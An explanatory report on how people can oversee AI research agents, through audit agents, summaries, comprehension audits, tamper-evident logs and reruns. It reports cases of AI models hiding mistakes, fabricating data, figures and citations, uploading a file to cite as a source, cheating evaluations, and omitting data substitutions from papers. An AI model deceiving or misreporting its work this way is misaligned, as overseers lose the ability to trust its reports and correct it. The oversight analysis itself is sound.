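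False claims would also usually be much rarer than one in two. An auditor that catches 96 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 4 percent of true ones would have an F1 of 0.96 in this test. Given 10,000 claims of which 100 are false, it would flag 96 false claims and 396 true ones, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms. A person would still have only 492 claims to check instead of 10,000, which helps a lot as long as they don't get used to dismissing the flags.

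Audit agents have also found faults that nobody planted. In one project, DiscoveryAgent was supposed to predict the effects of protein mutations without access to the test data. An audit agent traced suspicious saved predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The developers went back to the last checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. A biologist would immediately recognize this as a mistake, but would first have to find it among thousands of lines of code.

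In a small experiment, eight human reviewers each had an hour to look for errors in an AI-generated paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four received the paper and the code but could not use AI, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5. Because the second group had both a fuller record and an AI reader, the experiment can't show which helped more. That group still missed about nine in ten of the planted errors, which suggests that an hour is far too short for an open-ended search, even with a good assistant.

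One reviewer in that group used a figure in the paper to dispute a numerical inconsistency that an audit agent had reported. The agent then recognized that it had compared two different quantities and withdrew its objection. The reviewer could correct the agent only because they had looked at the figure themselves.

### What a person knows from a summary

Suppose the researcher skips the record and asks an audit agent for a one-page account of the weekend. The audit agent reports that the agents ran 400 experiments, that a named model wrote batch 17, and that nothing unusual happened. This may all be true if the audit agent was careful, but the researcher would believe the same things if it had searched half the files and guessed the rest. The researcher therefore knows what happened that weekend only to the extent that they have good reason to trust the audit agent.

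People often rely on intermediaries like this. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools for oversight to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Hardly any developers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, which is reasonable because the compiler follows fixed rules and has already been tested on countless other programs. An AI summarizer has to judge which of 320,000 events matter, and no fixed rule settles that. Trust in it has to rest on tests using similar records with known faults, like the tests of the audit agents.

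Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate, which they say nobody has done. *DiscoveryAgent* presents audit agents as a way to extend human oversight to more work than people could read. The experiments support using audit agents to decide what a person should read first. They are much too narrow to justify reading only what the agents select before changing the reward model or a safety test.

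A reader who won't look at any of the record is relying on trust alone, because nothing in it could change their mind. Links from each statement in a summary to the underlying entries make checking easy, but a few checks don't prove much. If 2 of the 20 statements in a summary are wrong, a reader who checks three at random has a 28 percent chance of finding an error, and one who checks ten has a 76 percent chance.

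Such checks also can't reveal what the summarizer left out. To find omissions, the reader has to start from the record, pick random entries and see whether the summary accounts for them. Five random experiments from the weekend would almost certainly all be losing ones, and a researcher whose summary mentioned only the winner would see that it had left them out.

Summarizing a summary makes omissions more likely. After each round, DiscoveryAgent has three agents merge the new findings into its running summary and remove repetition, and the audit agents can use the result to navigate the record. Someone who reads only an audit agent's account of that summary is two summaries removed from the experiments. If each summary preserved 95 percent of the important facts, 90 percent would remain after two summaries and 77 percent after five.

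The choice of summarizer also matters. A copy of the model that did the research may share that model's blind spots. For example, if the model routinely chooses text resembling the benchmark, its copy might leave this out of the summary. A summarizer built on a different model is less likely to make the same mistake, although both may have learned from similar data. Such omissions can occur without any intent to mislead, which would be a harder problem.

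With an hour on Monday, the researcher could spend ten minutes on a summary from a different model and twenty on a few randomly chosen experiments. They could spend the other thirty reading the entries on the reward model themselves, because the benchmark score is least informative about what the change to it might have done.

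## Understanding: whether reading a record is enough

A researcher might read every entry about the reward model, remember them all correctly, and still have no idea what would happen if someone adjusted the model again.

### Four ways to have a fact

Suppose one entry records that the old reward model gave padded answers high scores, so the agents made it subtract points for length. The researcher could have this information in four ways.

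| What the researcher has | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Access | Find the entry when someone asks about it |
| Knowledge | Say, without looking, that the reward model now subtracts points for length |
| The reason | Explain that padded answers used to score too well, and recognize one |
| Prediction and repair | Foresee that the new model may shorten its answers by skipping steps, and know which setting to change if it does |

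The last row matters because a length penalty could work against the worked solutions that the agents added to the data mixture to stop the model from skipping steps. Both changes are in the record, but there may be no entry that connects them. A researcher who knew both facts but didn't connect them would pass a factual quiz and miss the possible conflict.

People can also do something well without being able to explain how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that people can fish or tell jokes well, and notice and correct their own lapses, without following rules they could state. He said someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, besides reciting that force equals mass times acceleration, a person with Newton's theory of mechanics can see how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and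 can recognize new cases where it applies.

### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur based his influential essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) on these examples and Ryle's notion of a theory. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. His argument has five steps.

1. People will want to change any program that they use, because the world around it changes.
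2. To make a change well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
3. No list of rules or criteria can capture that resemblance, any more than it could capture what makes two faces, tunes or wines alike.
4. The people who built the program can see the resemblance because they have a theory of it. They can relate each part of the program to the world, justify it, and work out how to meet a new demand. Since this ability depends on judgements that nobody can reduce to rules, no document can fully contain it.
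5. Newcomers therefore have to acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance.

Naur calls a program dead once its team breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. He concludes that rebuilding the team's theory of the program from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

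The first step holds for training pipelines, because developers usually train each new model with a modified version of the previous recipe. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a blog post named after Naur's essay, also calls his ideas directly relevant to most research software.

Naur's main evidence for the later steps is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend a good compiler written by group A to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested easy solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler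 without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but unstructured additions had made it useless.

This shows that motivated, competent people can study a full set of documents and still miss the point of a design. But the documents discussed at length the features that group B overlooked, so the case is better evidence that reading wasn't enough than that the relevant facts couldn't be written down.

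Naur's second case is a company that sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The company's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full time for years and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers had documentation and training but regularly got stuck, usually because they had misunderstood the documents, and the company's programmers could easily clear up the problem. Both cases come from Naur's own experience or what others told him of theirs, and neither includes a controlled comparison.

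The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. Even if no rule can define a resemblance, a document can contain more than rules. A stranger can learn to recognize a face from photographs without a definition of it, and a programmer might similarly learn from worked examples of good and bad changes. The code may help too. The blog post *Holding A Theory* describes first reading Naur as saying that a program's structure expresses the theory behind it, then being disappointed on rereading to find that he places the theory only in programmers' minds. If the structure does express some of the theory, a careful reader can recover that part.

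Naur also makes a weaker claim, that rebuilding a theory from documents takes a lot of time and effort at best and may produce one that conflicts with the code. This is much easier to believe, and the problems it describes are bad enough for a company that has to decide by Monday afternoon.

### Two teams with the same archive

Suppose a team builds a post-training recipe over several months and keeps a complete record, and a second, equally skilled team gets a copy. Both teams can find out in minutes which model wrote batch 17. But if someone asks what would happen if the company doubled the length penalty, the first team may be able to answer at once, because they tried something like it in March and remember how clipped the answers became. The second team's copy includes the March run, but they have to think to look for it.

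To test Naur's claim, the company could ask both teams to predict the effects of 20 changes to the recipe and then try each change. The builders would almost certainly do better on the first day. If the readers caught up after a month of study, the archive would have been enough, only slow to absorb. Naur's strong conclusion holds only if the builders keep some of their lead however long the readers study.

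No person is in the builders' position for the weekend run, so the researcher has group B's problem without a group A to ask. The company could load an agent's saved context into a fresh copy and question the copy, which it can't do with an employee who has left. But the copy's explanations might not be faithful.

### Learning from what other people wrote

People do learn from documents. Physics students learn mechanics from textbooks, and programmers take over code from strangers. In their proposal for comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues assume that people can recover lost knowledge of a system this way, though not quickly. If an expert leaves, those who extend the expert's work must regain an understanding of it within a set period, and two months would be reasonable for an important system.

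A good textbook has selected material in a sensible order, and exercises with answers that show readers when they have misunderstood. A log of 320,000 events has none of this. To learn from it, readers need enough background to follow it, enough time, something to try for themselves, and a way to discover that they were wrong.

Replayable experiments can provide the last two. A reader can predict what will happen without the length penalty, then rerun the recipe without it and compare. Even the 399 losing experiments can serve as exercises. An engineer could hide the scores, show a colleague two of the recipes and ask which did better and why. Ideally, the engineer would rerun both recipes a few times first, so that luck doesn't decide which answer counts as right.

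People can also write down more of what they know when they have a reason to. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Developers described turning unwritten knowledge into context and standards that guide AI agents. Some knowledge that could be written down probably stays in people's heads because nobody has needed to record it. But the survey relies on self-reports and doesn't measure how much of their knowledge the agents or other people can use.

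### A randomized experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

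All participants first did a short warm-up exercise without AI, then had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks using the Trio library. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because AI or a web search can easily correct small slips. They told participants to work as fast as they could.

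Keeping the comparison group from using AI was surprisingly hard. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the group used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17 percent. This gap is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, and one this large would arise by chance only about one time in 100 if AI made no difference. People with AI finished in about 23 minutes and people without it in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

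The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from having to fix these errors themselves. That would be a problem for oversight, because a supervisor of agents mostly has to find errors.

They also watched the recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

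| How people used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
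| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the habits caused the scores. Still, the two people who did best let AI write the code first and then worked to understand it, which is roughly what someone does when they study a record of an agent's work. Copying the AI's code out by hand brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it. A rule that makes researchers scroll through every page or tick a box beside each entry probably wouldn't help much either.

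The participants who worked without AI also provide evidence against Naur's strongest conclusion, because they learned a fair amount about Trio in less than half an hour without speaking to anyone who built it. But Trio's developers designed it to be easy to use, the instructions resembled a tutorial, and 38 of the 52 participants had used a similar library before. Using a library is also easier than changing a program's design, which is what group B did badly.

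The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. It can't show whether the difference lasts or how AI help would affect experienced researchers in their own field. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, since agents need even less from people, but they didn't test any. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other controlled experiments with a similar pattern, in which AI often improves the work people do with it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or worse. The effect depends heavily on how people use it. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage data is unlikely to settle whether it is, because the data shows people applying skills much more clearly than acquiring them.

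### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that organizations should decide how much understanding people must keep. They write that as AI systems increasingly deliver fluent, correct and complete results, people who rely on them gradually lose the ability to explain the work, check it or step in. They call this the capability–comprehension gap, in which people perform better with AI but understand the task less and less.

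A company can easily overlook this gap. Suppose a team solves 60 percent of its training faults in 2025 without AI. A year later it solves 90 percent with AI, but would solve only 40 percent without it. A manager sees the rise from 60 to 90 percent, but nobody learns that the team's success rate without AI has fallen from 60 to 40 percent until the AI is unavailable or is itself the cause of the fault.

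According to Lin and colleagues, current approaches to transparency, user control, AI literacy and governance don't define what people must still understand after delegating work to AI for a long time. They propose a cognitive integrity threshold, which Bodkin and colleagues summarize as the level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Organizations would periodically check, without AI help, whether people are still above it, and take corrective action if they aren't.

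It's hard to say where that level lies. Understanding probably declines gradually, and a person may know enough to catch a crude mistake but not a subtle one. The right minimum also depends on the job, since someone who approves changes to a reward model needs to know more about it than someone who schedules the chips. Bodkin and colleagues accept the principle but point out that Lin and colleagues don't specify how to apply it to the most advanced AI developers and don't include an audit that can stop work. A company can still set a minimum for each job without assuming that oversight fails at exactly that point.

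### Guiding research instead of reviewing it

Some AI safety researchers think people should guide agents during the research, because reviewing finished work is a poor way to understand it. When the goal is fixed, such as making a program faster, a person can test whether the agents have reached it. Exploratory research has no fixed goal to test against. The agents follow some leads and drop others, and an early mistake can spoil every experiment that builds on it. Someone who helped make these choices already knows what the alternatives were and doesn't have to reconstruct the choices from the final result.

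In the weekend run, the agents could stop every 12 hours and present the most promising directions. The researcher would pick one and write down what they expect it to do. By Monday, the researcher would have made four or five choices and found out where their expectations were wrong, which is close to the practice that Naur thinks people need. The stops would also take up much of the researcher's weekend, or leave the agents idle until the researcher replied.

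Being involved doesn't guarantee learning, though. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who kept going back to the AI to fix or check their code were busy throughout and had the worst scores. A researcher who always picks the direction the agents recommend would be in much the same position. The two people who questioned the AI after it had written the code did better than the seven who wrote their own. This doesn't support the view that people have to take part from the beginning, but nine people are too few to settle the question. The high scorers all tried to work out why the code did what it did.

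It makes sense to reserve guidance for choices that are hard to reverse or that can't be judged by a score, such as what the reward model should reward. For the rest of the 400 experiments, the researcher would have to rely on the record. Either way, the company has to ask the researcher to find out whether they understand the change, because it can't tell from their calendar or reading history.

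### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose making that examination a condition for continuing the work. If the people responsible for a piece of research couldn't explain it to an independent auditor, the auditor could halt any release that depends on it. The auditors would preferably come from outside but spend months inside the company, with access to its code, documents and plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to embedded outside evaluators, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

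The auditors examine a *contribution*, which is any meaningful unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It is defined by its purpose and effect, so one contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. The whole weekend run would therefore be one contribution, and the researcher would have to answer for it.

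Auditors can choose contributions because they are important or new, or because there are signs that nobody looked at them closely. They also choose some at random, so that the results can reveal trends. They then read the designs, code, results and decision records, partly to see what people understood at the time. They may use AI to find and learn the material, but have to know it well enough to run the meeting themselves. If they decide an audit isn't worthwhile, they can skip it and write a report explaining why, unless they chose the contribution at random.

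The people responsible for a contribution hear about the audit only when the auditors are ready, and the meeting follows too soon for them to fill serious gaps in their understanding. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why it was designed that way, what it depends on and how it can fail, and follow up on the answers. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Any member of the team may answer any question.

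How much they need to know depends on the subject.

| Required depth | What it applies to | Example from the weekend run |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the code, and the process | Why does the reward model subtract points for length, and what else did the agents try? |
| Good familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | What makes you think that the two-point gain wasn't luck? |
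| Limited understanding | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | Nobody has to explain which weights make the new model skip fewer steps |

The limited tier addresses the objection that nobody understands modern AI models well enough to pass. The deep tier is still demanding, and a researcher who approved the weekend run after reading one page would probably fail it.

The auditors then give one of three grades.

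| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team can answer adequately on every important aspect | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or a recent departure left one | The team must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area | Development of the contribution and any release that depends on it stop until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |

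The halt also applies to releases for internal use, which matters because companies use their most capable models internally before the public gets them. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the company would have to suspend the unit's right to release anything, roll back affected releases and add safeguards.

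Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In one, agents have written about 70 percent of a program that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Colleagues have reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests pass. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, and the leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

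The team had access to this fact, since the colleague could find it during the meeting. But nobody knew it, and a regulator who checked only whether the company kept good records would have found nothing wrong.

In the other case, one benchmark score moves by six points during a test. The engineer names three possible causes, runs the test again, gets normal results and submits the report without finding out which one was responsible. The reasoning is flawed because a normal second run doesn't justify ignoring the first. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer can explain what happened and what remains unknown. Bodkin and colleagues want the audit to measure only understanding, and think people will hide less if honest mistakes don't make them fail. A pass therefore doesn't mean the work is sound or safe, and a company would still need other people to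 check that.

### How many random audits it takes

Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*. If failures are independent of one another, *n* random audits all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To make this at least *p*, the company needs

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *p*.

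Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

If one contribution in ten would fail and the company wants a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure, it needs ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9 audits, rounded up to 22. Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance.

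The number of audits needed grows quickly as failures get rarer. If one contribution in 1,000 would fail, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure takes ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 2,300 audits. That would take 22 years at two a week, the pace Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a pilot. Random audits, like random samples of a record, can reveal a widespread problem. Here that would be a general loss of understanding among staff, the main danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind. Random audits will almost certainly miss one badly understood change to one reward model, so auditors might examine every change to a reward model or a safety test.

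The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they see. If they miss three in ten, a true failure rate of 10 percent looks like 7 percent, and the company needs 32 audits instead of 22. Even 22 passes in a row would only be good evidence that fewer than one contribution in ten would fail, so a company that makes thousands of changes could still have many that their contributors don't understand.

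### Cramming, blame and the lack of a trial

Researchers could cram for the audit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice leaves little time, that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers, and that auditors can fail people who use AI to answer. They also hope that people will have less reason to cheat if a poor result doesn't count against them personally. A researcher who studied the weekend's record for two days and could then handle unexpected questions would have gained some real understanding, which could help with the next fault. But they would have approved the change before they had that understanding. Auditors could detect this more easily if the researcher had recorded a few predictions before approving the change.

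Scapegoating is harder to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. They reply that the audit covers only things the team should understand, that responsibility is shared, and that the company must fix the problem, while managers may not punish people or mark them down for a failure. These rules would help, but colleagues will still know whose answers delayed a release. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make staff more careful, and cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. It may be difficult to make people feel accountable while assuring them that they will face no consequences.

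The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried these audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their grading criteria immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, without the power to stop a release. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90 percent of the time. But if the auditors found hardly any gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

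A company could test whether reading the record is enough by giving it to engineers who are as skilled as the team but took no part in the work. After the outsiders had studied it for a few days, auditors would question them and the real team without knowing who belonged to which group. If the outsiders did much worse, the audit would be detecting something that people don't get from a few days with the record. If they did just as well, either the record was good enough to learn from or the questions were too easy. Testing a third group that hadn't seen the record could show which.

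## How records can mislead, and what makes them harder to game

A researcher can understand a record thoroughly and still be wrong about the research if the record is false or leaves out something important. How a company can guard against this depends on what caused the error or omission.

### One fact, four misleading pages

Suppose 40 of the benchmark's questions ended up in the weekend's training text. The new model was then trained on some of the questions used to test it, so its two-point gain is weak evidence that it improved. The agents' one-page summary could mislead the researcher about this in four ways.

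| Failure | What the researcher reads on Monday | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "The training text contains no benchmark questions." | The agent checked, but compared the text with an old version of the benchmark |
| Omission | Nothing about benchmark questions | The agent found the 40 questions, but nobody had asked it to report on overlap |
| Account shaped to please its reader | "Overlap with the benchmark is minimal and should not affect the result." | The agent found the 40 questions, and its training had favoured reassuring sentences |
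| Deliberate deception | "The training text contains no benchmark questions." | The agent found the 40 questions and expected the researcher to reject the recipe because of them |

A simple script with a bad template can produce honest errors and omissions, so neither requires a capable or ill-disposed agent. To please its reader, an agent has to write well enough to produce what readers like, and something in its training has to reward that, but it doesn't need a plan. Deliberate deception takes more ability, because the agent has to keep track of what the researcher knows and might check. It also takes some ill will, though the motive can be as simple as wanting the recipe approved.

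The honest and the deceptive agent wrote the same sentence, so the researcher can't tell them apart by reading the page. An engineer might be able to by checking the captured record for which benchmark file the script opened and whether the 40 matches appeared in output that the agent then read. If they did, the agent had the information. The engineer still wouldn't know why the agent left it out, because the reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones.

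The company needs to know which kind of failure occurred because the repairs differ. It can fix an honest error by correcting one script, and an omission by adding a question to the template. If agents are writing what they think readers want to see, it has to change how it trains or selects them. After a deliberate deception, it has to doubt everything else the agent wrote.

### Documented cases

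An honest error can persist despite a written rule against it. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an AI program he set to work on recognizing songs in live recordings by the band Goose. The program proposed experiments, wrote the code and chose what to try next, without asking him to approve each step. He told it to keep its training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split.

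However, the program was comparing pairs of recordings, and it had divided the pairs at random between training and test. No pair appeared in both, but performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test. The program could therefore score well by recognizing a performance from training instead of recognizing the song. When Meiklejohn had this corrected, the reported score fell.

Meiklejohn later stopped that project and started another under a written method designed to prevent the same failures. The method reserved 25 recordings for a final test, but the program opened 22 of them while it was still developing its approach. The method also ruled out an old assumption that the first and last 90 seconds of a track are composed and the middle is improvised, but the code used it anyway. After he ordered a clean-up, 1,120 files from the two abandoned projects remained in shared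 storage, and a later project loaded 131 of them. Removing those files barely changed its results, but without a record of where each file came from, nobody could have known that beforehand. This is one person's account of one project, and nothing in it suggests that the program was trying to deceive him.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found omissions in a more systematic test of two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. They secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test answers, so even a perfect method should score only about 80 or 70 percent. A higher score would show that something was wrong.

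Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test answers during training, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given. The AI Scientist v2 used a smaller sample or made-up data in 5 of 20 runs, and in four of those it reported scores between 97 and 100 percent. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. For one of them, the logs contained a harmless reason, that synthetic data would make training or prototyping faster. The papers from both Agent Laboratory runs omitted the change, as did some of the papers by The AI Scientist v2, so a reader would have taken their scores for results on the original data.

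In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself instructions to hide mistakes, which is harder to explain as carelessness. The instructions appeared in some of the working summaries that the model wrote during training for its own later use. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the model often followed them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that couldn't find certain historical data and proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. The GPT-5.6 Sol report was one of six from the previous six months that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a process for disclosing such cases.

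Two of the other reports concern false provenance. In one, a model failed to obtain some revenue figures, made them up, and said they came from the website it had been asked to use. In the other, a model solved a problem correctly with code, but the user wanted a web source. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model uploaded its own file to the internet to have something to cite. Scripps News lists fabricating a citation among the incidents. The upload worked, but the attempt to cite it failed. Someone who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong, because the answer was correct.

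OpenAI warned that the six reports don't show how often such behavior occurs. Mediafax does give rates for concealment, which OpenAI detected in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27 percent for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not find the invented revenue figures until ten days after the event.

### What auditors find in the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much an auditor gains from seeing a project's logs and code in addition to the finished paper. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. An AI auditor built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Random guessing would be right half the time.

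| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Faults caught, paper alone | Faults caught, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Misused measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Only the best test result reported | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

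The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaked test data, since the auditor could read the code that splits the data. It helped less with unsuitable benchmarks, where the auditor flagged 87 percent of the bad choices but also 42 percent of the good ones, perhaps because judging a benchmark means weighing the reasons for choosing it as well as checking facts.

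A company shouldn't expect the same rates in practice. Luo and colleagues told the auditor which fault to look for and gave it rules for recognizing it. They also inserted many of the faults by hand, because leaked data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work. When they inserted leaked data, they changed the logs to match, so the fault was visible to the auditor by design. They acknowledge that their method may miss faults that don't appear in the logs. The model is from 2025, though, and a newer one might do better with the same files.

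Human reviewers also seem to benefit from an audit agent. In *DiscoveryAgent*'s small trial with eight reviewers, the group with an audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 21, of which 1 matched. The remaining reports were not necessarily wrong, since the paper may also have had errors that weren't planted.

An evaluator who doesn't know how a model reached its results may not even be able to interpret its score. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR, which could read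 the model's raw chain of thought, considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who had missed the cheating would have published the larger figure without knowing it was unreliable.

### What automatic capture establishes

The simplest protection against a misleading account is a captured record, because an agent can't keep a file out of it by forgetting or choosing not to mention the file.

Captured records can also outlast attempts to remove them. In September 2026, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI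 Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, it called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Companies can leave things out, as agents can, and in this case the useful record was kept by the wiki rather than by OpenAI or its agents.

Automatic capture establishes that an event took place on monitored equipment, but not what happened elsewhere or whether a file's contents match its name. One of the agents in OpenAI's reports noticed that some sources' versions didn't match their labels and told its later self not to mention the mismatch. An automatic log of that work would record the labels accurately as written, but anyone who relied on them would be wrong about the data.

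### Hash chains

A log can't be trusted if somebody can edit it unnoticed. Append-only storage is meant to prevent such edits, and a *hash chain* makes them detectable if somebody gets around that restriction. Each entry in the chain has a hash, a short code computed from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash.

For example, three training runs might score 61.2, 60.8 and 63.1. To compute each run's code, this toy version of the program multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new score in tenths of a point, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first run has no previous code, so the program starts from 0.

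| Run | Score | Calculation | Code (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 0 × 31 + 612 = 612 | 612 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 612 × 31 + 608 = 19,580 | 637 |
| 3 | 63.1 | 637 × 31 + 631 = 20,378 | 438 |

Suppose somebody then lowers the second score to 58.8 to make the third run look more impressive. The second code becomes 617 and the third becomes 815, although nobody touched the third score. An auditor who wrote down 438 on Saturday night can tell on Monday that an earlier entry has changed.

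Someone could easily fool this toy version by adjusting another score until the last code came out at 438 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code.

The auditor's note is essential because anyone who controls the whole chain can change an entry and recompute every code after it, and the new chain will look consistent. The company therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone who can't be overruled by the people or agents who keep the log. If it sends the code once a week, the most recent entries are unprotected for up to a week.

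Even a perfect chain establishes only the record's integrity, meaning that it is unchanged. The record may still have been false or incomplete from the start. If the second run really scored 58.8 and an agent entered 60.8, the chain will preserve the false score. If the agents ran a fourth experiment and never logged it, the chain of three will pass every test. A regulator therefore can't rely on a company's claim of "tamper-proof" records to rule out either problem.

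To check whether a record is complete, an auditor needs a count from another source. Suppose the weekend's record lists 400 runs of six chip-hours each, or 2,400 chip-hours, but the data centre's own meter shows 2,700. The missing 300 chip-hours would be enough for 50 more runs. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as crashed jobs, but the auditor can now ask how those 300 chip-hours were used.

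### Running the experiment again

Rerunning an experiment tests a reported score directly, and the choice of rerun determines what the auditor learns.

| What the auditor reruns | What a matching result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same code, data and random seed | The agents really obtained this score | The score could be a lucky one |
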